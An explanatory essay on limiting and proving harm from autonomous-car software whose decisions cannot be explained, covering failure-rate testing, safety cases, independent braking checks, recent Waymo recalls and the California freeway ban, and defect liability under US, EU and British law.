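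The rate of a particular failure is best measured per relevant encounter. Suppose cars used to enter one closed lane in 500. It would take 1,500 encounters without an error to show that they now do so less often, and 15,000 to show that they do so less than a tenth as often. Ordinary driving may take a long time to produce that many encounters. An explanation can save much of that time, because engineers who know that a certain spacing of the cones caused the error can build many versions of that scene and test the repair directly. Without an explanation, they have to guess which scenes to test or wait for them to occur on the road.

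### Limiting the harm from a part nobody can explain

Before release, developers set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's goal is "absence of unreasonable risk". It breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each and collects evidence that the system meets them. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, describes what a safety case should cover without prescribing a design. A safety case can therefore include a network whose decisions nobody can explain, as long as other evidence shows that something limits the harm from its bad decisions. It matters a great deal who judges that evidence, and Waymo applies its own criteria when it approves a release.

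An independent check of the planned trajectory can limit the harm. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. A short program can reject any plan to continue at that speed when an obstacle is closer than this, whatever led the network to propose it.

Cars already check human drivers in this way. By Waymo's account, automatic emergency braking halves the number of crashes into the car ahead, and it works without identifying why the driver failed to brake. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports NHTSA's estimate that requiring it on new light vehicles would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries, although the agency has just postponed the deadline by two years. Such a check can also catch software errors. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the factory-fitted braking that Uber had switched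 off usually kept the car from hitting the woman.

How well a check works depends on how independent it is. Let $p$ be the chance that a plan is dangerous and $m$ the chance that the check misses a dangerous plan despite having correct information. In a fraction $c$ of dangerous plans, the error that misled the planner also misleads the check. The chance that a dangerous plan gets through is then

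$$P = p\,[\,c + (1-c)\,m\,].$$

If 1 in 100,000 plans is dangerous ($p$) and the check misses 1% of dangerous plans ($m$), a fully independent check lets through one dangerous plan in every 10 million plans. If a tenth of the dangerous plans come from an error that the check also makes, and it misses all of those, about one in 920,000 gets through, roughly eleven times as many.

In some of the best-known crashes, a check would have failed if it had shared the driving system's errors. In Tempe, a check that relied on Uber's mistaken forecasts would have let the car keep driving until it was almost too late. After the San Francisco impact, a check based on the Cruise car's own object list would have found nothing under the car. But in the bus crash, the lidar had detected the bus correctly, so a check that used the lidar data directly would probably have made the car brake.

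Waymo's cars already have a separate layer that checks every trajectory, and they still drove into closed lanes. The public reports don't explain why. A lane between cones may be physically clear, so a check for obstacles won't reject a trajectory through it unless the system has identified the lane as closed.

The second of Waymo's November recalls concerns a similar gap. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped at the signal of a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies. A check that used only the current view would have approved the plan to move off.

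A more sensitive check catches more errors, but it also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often, and hard braking on a clear road can cause a crash. According to IEEE Spectrum, NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints about unexpected braking.

Testing by outsiders can reveal problems before release, again without explaining them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 abilities they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They also found previously unknown dangerous situations. Such tests can identify an unsafe system, but finding the remaining faults of a system that seldom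 crashes is much harder.

Regulators can also limit where a car drives. California's DMV gained the power to impose these restrictions in April 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, and used it to ban Waymo from freeways while leaving the rest of its service running. The ban removes the hazard even if no one knows why the cars enter closed lanes. Limiting where cars drive wouldn't work as well for failures involving hand signals or school buses, which a car can encounter on almost any street.

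Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely before they can return to the freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The DMV is thus asking for evidence of better behaviour, and an explanation of the failures would matter mainly in helping Waymo produce that evidence.

Monitoring after release found the closed-lane problem twice before anyone was hurt. That was a partial success, but the cars were entering zones where people might have been working, and the incidents started again after the first repair failed.

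### Proving a defect in court

An injured person needs a legal claim that can succeed for a single crash. In the United States, such claims depend mostly on state law. A person suing a manufacturer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

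Lawyers can often argue that a car was defective without explaining why its network failed. They can argue that it should have had an independent brake, a better warning or a rule against moving after a collision until someone has located the pedestrian. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs argued partly that Tesla had made misleading claims about Autopilot. A company can use its low crash rate to argue that the design is reasonable overall, but this doesn't rule out a defect that a cheap safeguard would have fixed.

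Many American courts also accept a form of indirect proof called the malfunction doctrine. They may infer a defect if a product fails in a way that ordinarily happens only when something is wrong with it, and if the evidence makes other causes unlikely. The doctrine could well apply to a driverless car that swerves into a wall on a dry, empty road. In a supervised car, the injured person would also have to show that the driver probably didn't turn the wheel. The case may then depend on whether the log shows who steered, even if it doesn't show why the model failed.

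The European Union goes further in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But the court must presume the defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered.

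The directive also covers cases in which technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The injured person then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but that will be difficult if its own engineers can't say why the model acted as it did. The maker therefore bears part of the burden when its system is hard to explain. The rule helps the injured person less when the car's behaviour was not obviously wrong, such as when the car had half a second to choose between braking and swerving.

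Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays, and the victim doesn't have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the two companies may have to argue about what went wrong inside the software.
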